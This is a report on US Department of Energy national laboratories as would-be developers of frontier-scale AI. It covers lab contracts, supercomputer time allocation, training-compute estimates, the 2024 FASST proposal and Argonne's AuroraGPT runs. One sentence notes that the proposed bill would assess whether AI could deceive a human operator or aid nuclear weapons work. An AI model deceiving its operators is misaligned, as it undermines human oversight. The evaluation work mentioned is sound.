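# US Department of Energy National Laboratories as Developers of Frontier-Scale AI Models

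## The national laboratories and what frontier scale means

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) oversees 17 national laboratories, a system that grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Their researchers work on particle physics, materials, energy, climate and nuclear weapons, and several of the laboratories house supercomputers among the fastest in the world. Since 2024 the department has also proposed to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models of its own for science and national security. So far private companies have trained the largest models, and a single training run can cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. Whether a government laboratory could do the same depends partly on how the laboratories work and partly on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model.

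### Government property, private staff

Ten of the 17 laboratories, including Argonne near Chicago and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, belong to DOE's Office of Science, which funds basic research. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. The remaining four, including Idaho National Laboratory, report to other DOE offices.

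Sixteen of the 17 national laboratories are federally funded research and development centres, which the government pays for and a private body runs. There are 39 such centres across the government, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* page. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2017), calls them government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO). The government operates the remaining laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, itself.

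Contractor-operated laboratories run under management and operating contracts. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* page traces this model to the Manhattan Project, whose Army managers hired companies and universities to recruit scientists quickly. Congress kept the model in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The department sets the objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles daily operations. According to a Department of Energy guide to these contracts, their purpose is to have contractors perform the agency's mission in place of civil servants.

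The Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231* with the University of California shows this division at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. DOE provides the land, buildings, utilities and equipment, which the government owns or leases, and the university must run the laboratory and carry out the missions and programs that DOE assigns. Office of Science contractors earn an average fee of less than 1% of a laboratory's operating budget. According to the department's *Office of Science National Laboratories* page, a yearly appraisal determines both the fee and the contractor's chance of extra years on the contract. DOE can also replace a contractor without breaking up the laboratory.

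Four laboratories matter most for large-scale computing:

| Laboratory | Part of DOE | Operating contractor | Main supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | UT-Battelle, LLC | Frontier |
| Argonne | Office of Science | UChicago Argonne, LLC | Aurora |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Office of Science | University of California | Perlmutter |
| Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC | El Capitan |

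The other two weapons laboratories have similar arrangements. Triad National Security runs Los Alamos, and National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia runs Sandia, according to the laboratory directors' council's 2020 list (NLDC, 2021).

The computers belong to the government. The computing policy of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates Frontier, classes all computers, networks and storage systems as property of the United States. So when Oak Ridge trains a model, employees of UT-Battelle do the work on a federal machine, for a mission that DOE has assigned. "The developer" could mean the company or the department, and this ambiguity matters once a law places duties on developers. Ownership is also less clear for newer machines, since DOE is acquiring some of them through partnerships with chip makers. For example, Argonne's planned Solstice and Equinox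 involve NVIDIA and Oracle, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* page.

### How a project gets time on a machine

Laboratory staff who want to train a model on Frontier or Aurora must compete with outside scientists for most of the machines' time. That time is measured in node-hours. A node is one of the separate computers that make up a supercomputer; Frontier has 9,856 of them, each with four AMD MI250X accelerator chips. OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* gives the charge for a job as the number of nodes requested multiplied by the time the job runs, even if most of each node sits idle.

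The largest programme, INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), allocates up to 60% of the available time on the two machines. *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) lists 30% for a second programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), and 10% for each facility's director to allocate at their discretion. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) instead gives a range of 10% to 30% for ALCC on each machine.

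Outside scientists first judge an INCITE proposal's merit and likely impact, and then the computing facilities check that its code can use the machine efficiently. A committee of facility managers picks the winners, subject to DOE's approval. Applicants can come from universities, laboratories, companies or foreign institutions. Each institution on a winning proposal must sign a user agreement with the facility before its people can log in. Access is free for researchers who publish, while anyone who wants to keep the results proprietary pays the full cost. INCITE accepts machine learning projects but prohibits certain data, including personal information, classified material and information about developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A model that needed weapons data therefore could not be developed through INCITE. El Capitan, the NNSA machine, is on neither programme's list.

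Berrill and colleagues report that applicants requested 82 million node-hours on Frontier for 2026 and that 50 projects received a total of 37 million. Their slides give an average award of 827,000 node-hours, but those figures imply about 740,000. The median award was 700,000 node-hours. A project running on every node of Frontier at once would use that up in 71 hours.

Neither the INCITE call nor Frontier's queue policy forbids a single project outright from using the whole machine for longer. But INCITE expects awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours, and 2 million node-hours is eight and a half days of all of Frontier. Anyone who wants more has to justify the request and discuss it with the programme's managers.

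The queue favors large jobs but limits how long each can run. DOE requires OLCF to devote a large part of Frontier to very big jobs, so a job on 5,645 nodes or more enters the queue as though it had already waited eight days. INCITE also generally expects applicants to use at least 20% of the machine. But the largest ordinary job can use 9,472 nodes for at most 12 hours, so a team with 2 million node-hours would have to save its model, stop, queue again and resume about 18 times. Projects that exceed their allocation keep running at a much lower priority, and past 125% OLCF treats their jobs as if they had joined the queue a year later than they did. Staff grant exceptions case by case. Users can ask OLCF for longer runs or a reserved block of nodes, and ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy* includes a weekly "Big Run Day" on Aurora.

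This way of allocating time suits a scientist who needs an enormous machine for a few days, but it suits a months-long training run poorly. DOE has begun to divide up time in other ways. Oak Ridge's Lux opened in November 2026 with 3.5 million node-hours a year. The Vanguard USA reported that about half will go to the Genesis Mission, the department's AI-for-science programme, and the rest to AMD, DOE's partner in the machine.

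### Counting training compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers that can have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Machine speed is measured in FLOP per second, and an exaflop machine performs 10^18 FLOP per second.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI models, describes two ways to estimate the total in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. One starts from the hardware:

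training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × time

The third term matters because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, so large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of the speed on the data sheet. Epoch gives the example of an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA's V100, which has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 86,400 seconds per day and an assumed 30% of peak, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

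Supercomputer rankings, however, are misleading about the peak speed that matters for training AI models. The Top500 list orders machines by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. El Capitan reaches 1.809 exaflops, second in the world behind China's LineShine at 2.198, and Frontier and Aurora come next. Simulations of physical systems often need 64-bit numbers because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate much rougher arithmetic, so developers usually train them with 16-bit numbers. A 16-bit number takes a quarter of the memory, so a chip can move and multiply many more of them each second. How many more depends on the chip's design, so two machines with equal Top500 scores may train models at quite different speeds. Even at 64 bits, speed depends on which of a chip's circuits are used. OLCF rates each half of an MI250X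 at 23.9 teraflops (trillion FLOP per second) on its general-purpose units and 47.9 on its specialised matrix units.

The format can also determine whether training works. OLCF recommends the 16-bit format BF16 for machine learning on Frontier because the alternative, FP16, is more likely to round very small values to zero, which stops some models from learning. Epoch counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 64-bit one in its totals. Comparing a laboratory's 64-bit rating with a company's 16-bit total would therefore understate what the laboratory could do, perhaps by several times. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses 16-bit speeds throughout to convert the capacity of commercial data centres into training runs per month.

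At the top of INCITE's expected range, an ordinary award provides 2 million node-hours on Frontier, or 8 million chip-hours. Under the generous assumptions that each chip runs ten times faster at 16 bits than its 64-bit rating of 47.8 teraflops, and that training achieves 40% of that peak, the formula gives about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The median award would yield about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch's other method counts operations from the model's design and needs no knowledge of the hardware. Passing one token (a word or fragment of a word) through a network takes roughly two operations per parameter, the parameters being the adjustable numbers that training sets. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about twice as much again. That makes six:

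training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed in training

Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to compute. The number of tokens matters just as much, and a laboratory could run a trillion-parameter model for a few training steps to test the software and use almost no compute by frontier standards. Many recent models also use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count toward compute. A trillion-parameter model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A conventional model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, uses four times as much.

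### The yardsticks

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so most of the figures in circulation are outside estimates. Those below are Epoch AI's.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI | about 2 × 10^25 | speculative |
| Grok 2 (2024) | xAI | 3.0 × 10^25 | high precision |
| GPT-4o (2024) | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^25 | low precision |
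| GPT-4.5 (2025) | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | low precision |
| Grok 3 (2025) | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | high precision |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI | about 5 × 10^26 | reported chip-hours |

These estimates vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI based its Grok 2 estimate on training time, available hardware and xAI's statements. For some other models it worked backwards from benchmark scores, reasoning that models trained with more compute tend to score higher. The GPT-4 estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training duration. Epoch's "speculative" grade allows for an error of about 31 times in either direction, which for GPT-4 would mean a range from under 10^24 to over 6 × 10^26. The true value is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the figure is useful only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

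Laws and policies often use 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP of training compute as the threshold above which a developer takes on duties. GPT-4 probably falls just above the lower threshold. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed the higher one. "Frontier scale" here means 10^26 FLOP or more and does not refer to Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. The largest ordinary INCITE award provides 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-eighteenth of that amount. Berrill and colleagues value the average award at several million dollars, while Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million.

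The line is also lenient by now. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed the year-old Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and no reliable estimate seems to have been published for the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. If that pace held after Grok 4, the largest runs of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The companies that could confirm or correct this extrapolation have not done so, but it suggests that a laboratory that reached 10^26 would match the leading companies of early 2025 and might still be a factor of 25 behind the current ones.

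## FASST, the 2024 proposal for frontier-class government models

At an AI expo in Washington in May 2024, Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a programme for DOE to build its own leading AI models. By Epoch AI's estimates, no company had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP at the time. Turk asked the audience to imagine a ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. DOE published a roadmap on 16 July, and its September *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024) gives the aim as building "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI models".

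### The four pillars

DOE divided FASST into four pillars: data, computing, models and applications. DOE's accelerators, X-ray sources and genomics facilities produce vast amounts of data, but staff would have had to reorganise most of it before training a model on it. The computing pillar covered new energy-efficient supercomputers, the models pillar covered training, and the applications pillar covered adapting the trained models to particular jobs.

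In *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, a set of slides for a DOE advisory committee, Rick Stevens, who headed computing at Argonne and helped to design FASST, described how these parts would fit together. The training material would combine general text and code, including news, law, journal articles and software repositories, with scientific data from fields such as particle physics, climate and fusion. DOE's exascale machines would train one set of foundation models for open science and another for national security. Researchers would then tune those models for tasks such as running automated experiments or inverse design, which means starting from the properties a material should have and working back to its composition.

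Stevens listed 11 candidate models, including ones for the power grid, nuclear security, biology and manufacturing. A "knowledge integration" model, trained on papers, code and textbooks, would propose hypotheses, interact with human users and coordinate the other models. Laboratories already had smaller efforts under way, such as AuroraGPT at Argonne.

The American Institute of Physics's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) also reported his estimates of what this would take. Each model would need about 100 people to develop and evaluate it, and DOE would need about 2,000 more staff in all. Around 200,000 researchers might use the models each day. Building them could "completely consume" both Frontier and Aurora, so DOE would have to buy more machines to keep its other research going.

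The staffing figure looks low. Stevens's own slides list 327 authors for Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, more than three times his figure for one FASST model. The slides also describe a trend towards fewer, more universal models, which fits poorly with a plan for 11 specialised ones. DOE never publicly settled how large the models should be. Neither its request for information nor the Senate bill to authorise FASST set a target in FLOP.

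### Why the government would build them

The scientific argument for FASST was that companies would not do the work. Stevens said the companies he had talked to were interested but could not afford to train their consumer models on the enormous amounts of data that DOE generates. Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told Axios that FASST would concentrate on problems in which the private sector would not or could not invest. It would focus more on models that handle the language of biology or physics than on chatbots that recommend holidays.

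For national security work, DOE had classified data that no company could collect for itself, including decades of nuclear weapons research. Divyansh Kaushik, then at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, supported FASST but warned that if DOE trained models on this data and kept them all in one place, an adversary who broke in could extract the secrets from the models themselves.

Stevens also argued that the government could not regulate AI without expertise independent of the companies it regulated, and that DOE could supply that expertise as a neutral party. DOE planned to use its own models partly to study how large models work and which signs of trustworthiness are reliable. This argument is harder to assess because Stevens's slides do not explain why regulators would need to build models, or at what scale. Building a model gives a laboratory control over the training data and access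 to every stage of training, but evaluators can also learn a great deal by testing companies' models, as the NNSA was already doing in 2024.

Senators also cited competition with China. At a hearing on 12 September 2024, Joe Manchin, who chaired the energy committee, displayed a chart that gave China 37% of high-quality AI research papers and the United States 13%. He took it as proof of how far behind the country was, but paper counts are weak evidence of which country had the best models. In May, Stevens had called the United States the clear leader in commercial AI.

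Manchin also asked whether Congress was paying the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, to recreate what DOE already had. Fu replied that the foundation supports individual researchers and training, while DOE runs large teams on specific missions. The transcript, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research, Application* (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2025), also records a letter of support from AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron. These companies make chips and computers, and several had supplied DOE's supercomputers, so they stood to gain from the computing pillar.

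In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...* (2024), the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood pointed out the more basic difficulty that industry led AI in investment, scale and innovation, so DOE would be entering late. In supercomputing, DOE had led the world for decades and could set the direction for its suppliers.

### $12 billion over five years

Manchin and Senator Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act on 10 July 2024, six days before DOE's roadmap. Their bill authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. Adolfy Hoisie, who chairs a computing department at Brookhaven National Laboratory, gave the yearly split in a presentation in January 2025. Hoisie (2025), in *FASST & Related AI Initiatives*, divided the money as follows:

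| Pillar | Main contents | Per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Collecting and preparing scientific data | $700 million | 29% |
| Computing | New hardware and AI platforms, cloud partnerships | $1 billion | 42% |
| Models | Foundation models for science, energy and security | $500 million | 21% |
| Applications | Adapting models to DOE's missions | $200 million | 8% |

Congress had authorised DOE's existing AI research programme at $200 million for 2021, rising to $262 million for 2025, according to the copy of the statute at PolicyRisk. FASST would have multiplied the 2025 figure by nine. DOE's own 2025 budget request was for $455 million across all AI-related projects, much less than the bill proposed but 53% more than it spent in 2023.

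Companies published few figures for their spending on models in 2024, so it can only be roughly compared with the $500 million a year proposed for DOE's models. The closest available figure is Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for training Grok 4, a 2025 model. Grok 2, from 2024, used about one-seventeenth as much compute, so at the same price per operation its training run would have cost about $30 million. The real figure was probably higher, since computing was more expensive then. Even so, DOE's proposed yearly budget for models would have paid for several final training runs at 2024 scale, or one at 2025 scale.

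This money also had to cover staff, experiments and evaluation, not just final training runs. Split across Stevens's 11 models, it comes to about $45 million a year each. However, DOE would have bought its machines with the separate computing line, whereas a company's training cost includes the use of its chips. The two lines together come to $1.5 billion a year, enough for about three runs the size of Grok 4 if DOE had spent the money on nothing else. The bill also kept the sum level for five years, while the compute used for frontier models was growing about fivefold a year. The price of computing does not fall nearly that fast, so DOE could have paid for a smaller fraction of a frontier run each year.

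Kaushik thought the programme would need tens of billions of dollars over five years to compare with private investment. A former congressional staffer whom the laboratories had briefed in 2023 told Axios that the discussions had covered support on that scale. The $12 billion was therefore less than some of FASST's supporters had in mind.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

An authorisation law sets up a programme and suggests how much Congress may spend on it, but separate appropriations laws provide the money. DOE could do some of the work without new laws of either kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already directed it to build foundation models for science but, as Stevens noted, only with existing appropriations. DOE needed Congress to act before it could work on the scale he described.

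The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), would have required at least eight AI research centres at national laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year for five to seven years. It would have reserved 10% of the funds for training an AI workforce and required DOE to hire at least 500 researchers, a quarter of the number Stevens thought necessary. DOE would have had 180 days to start the programme and three years to develop "best-in-class" foundation models.

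On 21 November 2024 the committee sent the full Senate a rewritten version. It kept the four pillars, the eight centres and the 500 researchers, but dropped the $2.4 billion a year, the minimum for each centre and the 10% for training. The only remaining funding clause authorised "such sums as may be necessary" for screening foreign visitors to the laboratories. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* records that Manchin and Murkowski proposed the rewrite themselves. The committee filed no written report on it, according to *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry on the legislation-tracking site FastDemocracy. If the Senate had passed this version, FASST would have had a legal basis but no funding target for Congress.

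The House science committee approved a companion bill by voice vote on 25 September, a week after its introduction. FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists no later action. Neither bill reached the floor, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

On the day of the Senate hearing, DOE published the full text of its request for public comment on how to run the programme. The Department of Energy (2024) asked which scientific data it should convert into tokens first, how it should weigh the benefits of releasing models openly against national security, and how it should divide up computer time for training large foundation models. DOE noted that no response would bind it to pursue the project. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, replied that it wanted common standards so that researchers could combine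 data from different parts of DOE (SIIA, 2024).

### What DOE promised on safety

DOE's full name for the models pillar was "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems". On testing, Fu told the Senate committee that DOE was negotiating an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body set up to test advanced models. Fu also said the NNSA had been evaluating both open and proprietary models for some time. The bill added a programme to assess the risks of AI, including whether it could help with nuclear weapons or deceive a human operator.

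The bill placed very few requirements on the models that DOE would build. The provision closest to such a requirement directed the Secretary of Energy to "develop capabilities" so that agencies and companies could release open science models responsibly, and so that classified models would be secure and safely run. DOE could have complied by writing good testing tools and never applying them to its own models. Another clause required DOE to maintain strong cybersecurity in all the programme's AI work, but its purpose was to protect data. The bill did not require DOE models to pass a test before release, provide for outside review, or set a level of risk at which training had to stop. The main check would have been an annual report to Congress on progress, findings and spending.

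The bill's definition of a foundation model makes this gap more striking. A model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The drafters took this almost word for word from Biden's executive order, which used it to identify the models whose developers had to report their safety tests to the government. The bill used it to describe what DOE was supposed to build, and included no reporting duty. Read literally, the bill would have required DOE to develop potentially dangerous models within three years. Nobody seems to have intended this, since most of the models Stevens described were for subjects such as batteries and climate.

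FASST's supporters also presented it partly as a correction to excessive caution. In his slides, Stevens complained that the government had concentrated on reducing the risks of AI and neglected the advantages it could gain by investing. A few slides later, he argued that DOE could be a neutral source of expertise for regulators. He may have seen no conflict between the two, but a department that builds models to gain an advantage is not obviously a neutral judge of them.

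### How FASST ended

The plan was already changing when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order. Three days later, Hoisie showed the four pillars again, with question marks in place of the dollar amounts. He then outlined a "FASST 2.0". Its first item was to give DOE scientists first-class access to leading AI models, and it also called for testing commercial models on DOE's problems before deciding where to invest. The laboratories planned an event on 28 February for scientists to try OpenAI's leading model. Laboratory planners were now starting from companies' models, less than a year after Stevens had argued that companies would not do the work for science.

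DOE had reopened its request for public comments in December, and its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) cited "overwhelming public interest" as the reason. The new deadline was 17 February 2025, four weeks into the new administration. DOE does not appear to have announced the end of FASST. Lockwood later marked his notes on the programme as historic and wrote that Genesis had replaced it.

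In 2025, Congress appropriated $150 million for preparing DOE's scientific data and developing AI models. CounselStack's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Research Program* reproduces the provision, which made the money available until September 2026. The amount is one-sixteenth of the $2.4 billion a year that Manchin and Murkowski first proposed for FASST, which was not appropriated.

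Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, using the same laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data as FASST. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Historic Genesis Mission to Drive AI-Powered Scientific Revolution* describes the goal as the world's most powerful integrated discovery platform, whereas the FASST documents described the most powerful scientific models. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* reported federal commitments from more than 15 agencies that totaled less than half of FASST's $12 billion.

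By November 2026, the web address where DOE had presented FASST led to *What is Super Intelligence?*, a general page that uses the department's new label for AI and does not mention FASST.

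## AuroraGPT at Argonne

AuroraGPT is Argonne's attempt to train a general language model for science on its Aurora supercomputer. It began before FASST, and Rick Stevens led its planning. In 2023, press reports described a model with a trillion parameters. By August 2026, the largest model Argonne had finished had about six billion parameters.

### The trillion-parameter announcement

Intel, which made Aurora's processors, presented the project with Argonne at a supercomputing conference in Denver in November 2023. Converge Digest's *Argonne’s trillion parameter Aurora genAI project leverages Intel GPUs* (2023) called it a language model with one trillion parameters. According to Jon Peddie Research, Intel claimed that Aurora could handle a model of that size on just 64 nodes, and Argonne had run four copies at once on 256 nodes. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* reported that scientists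 were already training the model, under the name ScienceGPT.

The demonstration showed that such a model would fit in memory. Training with a standard method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the parameter, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. A trillion parameters need about 16 terabytes, and the graphics processors (GPUs) in 64 Aurora nodes have 49 terabytes. But 64 nodes would need more than five years to train a conventional trillion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, even at 40% of the GPUs' peak speed. *AERIS* (2025), a paper on an Argonne weather model, puts that peak at 458 teraflops per GPU in 16-bit arithmetic. Intel and Argonne were still testing the hardware, according to a November 2023 HPCwire report quoted in a timeline of the project by the commentator Alan D. Thompson.

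Argonne National Laboratory's *Project Overview* dates the start of AuroraGPT to March 2024. That month Foster (2024), one of the project's leaders, set out three phases: text models in 2023/24, basic multimodal models (which also handle data other than text) in 2024/25, and advanced scientific ones in 2025/26. By July, according to Thompson, Argonne planned three initial models with 7 billion parameters each.

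Argonne's most ambitious written target was a range of "8 billion to 400 billion or more" parameters, given in ALCF's *AuroraGPT*, the description of the project's supercomputer award. The description also calls the work a pilot project to develop methods for the kind of models that FASST envisioned. Argonne aimed to train each model on about 2 trillion tokens. A 400-billion-parameter model trained on that many tokens would have met the target but used 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of the 10^25 threshold and well short of GPT-4's estimated compute.

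### What Argonne trained

Sam Foreman, who co-leads AuroraGPT's training team, has reported its progress in a series of talks. *AuroraGPT* (Foreman, 2025) covers a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 64 nodes. The status of the later runs comes from *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture at Argonne's summer course on large-scale computing. The last column below uses the formula of six operations per parameter per token.

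| Model | Nodes | Tokens processed | Status in August 2026 | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT-7B | 64 | 2 trillion | finished | 7.1 × 10^22 |
| AuroraGPT-2B, three stages | 256 | 7.77 trillion | finished | 9.3 × 10^22 |
| AuroraGPT-2B, new software | 256 | 4.67 trillion | finished | 5.6 × 10^22 |
| 20B | 512 | 605 billion | 13% complete | 7.3 × 10^22 |
| 20B | 256 | 159 billion | 3% complete | 1.9 × 10^22 |
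| 80B | 512 | 14 steps | failed | about 3 × 10^20 |

The parameter counts in the model names are approximate. Argonne National Laboratory's model card for a version of AuroraGPT-7B lists 5.93 billion parameters, and *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) lists 1.986 billion for the three-stage 2B model. The smaller model used more compute because it processed almost four times as many tokens.

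The largest finished run used 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of 10^25 and less than a thousandth of 10^26. Intel's engineers did not use more compute than this for their own language models on Aurora. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter mixture of experts trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only about 1 billion parameters were active for each token, so the run used roughly 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

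A shortage of computer time probably does not explain these figures. A median INCITE award on Frontier would supply about 20 times what the 2B run used. Foreman's lecture gives that run's steps and tokens but not its duration, though his chart of training speeds allows a rough lower bound. None of the runs sustains 5,000 tokens per second per half-GPU, the unit that the software treats as a separate processor. The 2B run used 3,072 half-GPUs, so it needed nearly six days of uninterrupted computing at minimum.

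Even a completed 20B run would be far from frontier scale. It would use 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, one-eighteenth of 10^25. An 80B model trained for as long would use 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The published scores are for simple tests. After training on 440 billion tokens, the 20B model scored about 69% on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. In Foreman's comparison, it beat both 2B models despite training on far less text, which is the best sign that the larger model was worth training. The team also tracks scores on tests of common-sense reasoning and a harder set of science questions. Companies had used such tests for years before 2026, and the scores are weak evidence of whether a model could help a working chemist.

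Foreman also reports training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The three-stage 2B model ended at 2.03 and the other finished 2B model at 2.65. Much of that difference may come from the data. The loss dropped each time Argonne changed the mixture of text, and the last stage was mathematics and code, which tend to be more predictable than ordinary prose.

### Training on Intel chips

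Most software for training large models is written for NVIDIA chips and uses CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, but each of Aurora's 10,624 nodes has six Intel Data Center GPU Max 1550 chips. According to Foreman and colleagues, Megatron-DeepSpeed was the only training framework that worked at scale on these chips when AuroraGPT began. It combines NVIDIA's code for splitting a model across many chips with a library that saves memory. ALCF (2025) describes how engineers ported the framework's CUDA routines to Intel's chips and used it to train a protein model with 3.5 billion parameters at 4.11 exaflops.

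Maintaining this private version became a burden, and in early 2026 the team moved to torchtitan, a newer framework from Meta. Argonne still had to keep its own copy for Intel hardware and merge in changes made elsewhere, which it did 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, the team runs 50 training steps with fixed settings and accepts the update only if the loss, the size of the corrections and the peak memory exactly match those of the previous version. One test caught an update that made the software report a twelfth of the true loss. The training was still correct, so the model's behaviour would not have revealed the error.

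A worse bug arose because the team stored the master copy of every parameter in BF16, the 16-bit format that OLCF recommends for Frontier. Near 1.0, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. Certain scaling parameters start at exactly 1.0, and each training step should have changed them by about 0.000016, but rounding erased every change. The loss fell as expected, but the ARC-Easy score stayed at 27%, no better than guessing, for more than 17,000 steps. The team now keeps the master copy in 32 bits and uses BF16 only for the calculations. A corrected 20B run reached 44% after 800 steps.

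The 80B model failed in a different way. Foreman's team tried three optimizers, the algorithms that turn errors into corrections, and the calculations produced invalid numbers within 14 steps with all three. The longest attempt used about 6,100 node-hours. In June 2026, Foreman and colleagues listed as an open question whether the optimizers or the limited precision of BF16 caused the failure. By August, Foreman attributed it to the combination of BF16 and the model's very large matrices. He proposed increasing the size of the corrections more gradually and capping them, but his status table still listed the run as failed.

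### Keeping long jobs alive

Large jobs on Aurora fail often because the nodes work in lockstep, so one broken node stops the whole job. Foreman estimates that if each node fails about once a year, a job on 16,000 nodes would fail about 44 times a day. Aurora has fewer nodes than that, and AuroraGPT used only 256 or 512 of them, but bad nodes still ended at least five AuroraGPT production jobs in two weeks.

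In some failures, the nodes wait for one another indefinitely without producing an error message, and the job uses up its remaining time doing no work. Foreman's team wrote a program that detects when the job's log stops updating. In May 2026 a run stopped after step 37. After 30 minutes the program ended it, swapped in a spare node and restarted it, and the run had reached step 296 when its time ran out. Argonne requests a few extra nodes for these swaps, for instance 522 for a 512-node run.

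Restarting also depends on saved copies of the model, known as checkpoints. A checkpoint of the 20B model takes up 232 gigabytes, and writing it used to halt training for 23.6 seconds. The team cut this to 5.4 seconds by copying the model into ordinary memory and writing it to disk while training continued. An early version wrote from too many nodes at once, and the resulting network congestion crashed the job. Starting a job was also slow at first, because every process read the same thousands of small software files. Argonne now passes a single packed copy of them from node to node, which takes less than 13 minutes for almost 4,100 nodes.

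INCITE's preference for jobs that fill at least 20% of the machine, about 2,000 nodes on Aurora, conflicts with good training. The simplest way to occupy more nodes is to give each processor its own copy of the model and different text, which increases the batch, the amount of text used for each update to the model. Doubling the batch halves the number of steps only up to a point, after which extra nodes add little speed and training becomes unstable. Foreman and colleagues blame this conflict for bad models, and their production runs used only 2% to 5% of Aurora. Splitting one large model across many nodes avoids the problem, but only if the model is large enough to need them, and the 80B run showed how hard it was to move to larger models.

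Aurora also ran well below its peak speed. Foreman puts it at about 9% to 12% of peak for the 2B models and 17% to 22% for the 20B models, while Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical of large training runs.

### Scientific papers and the data actually used

*AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) lists about 100 million scientific papers among the material Argonne planned to gather, along with 2 trillion tokens of general text. Most of the papers are PDF files. Simple software misreads their formulas, columns and figures, while better programs are slow, so Argonne built AdaParse, which estimates how difficult each file is and chooses a program accordingly. Another tool, LSHBloom, removes duplicates, since the same paper can appear in several collections and a model trained on it repeatedly may memorise it. Thakur reports that LSHBloom ran 270% faster than the standard method with equal accuracy.

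Argonne also had to convert database records into text for the language model. Filling in a fixed sentence for every chemical or protein record produces millions of near-identical passages, so Argonne had other language models write up the records as prose. It instructed these models to stay close to the facts in each record and to write for a particular reader, such as a virologist or a geneticist.

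The software also has to mix the sources before training, because a model trained on one source after another would tend to forget the earlier ones. It draws every batch from all of them in fixed proportions, which requires an index of where each passage is stored. Building an index for 2 trillion tokens originally took an hour on a single processor, and ALCF reports that the team cut this to about two minutes by spreading the work across many processors.

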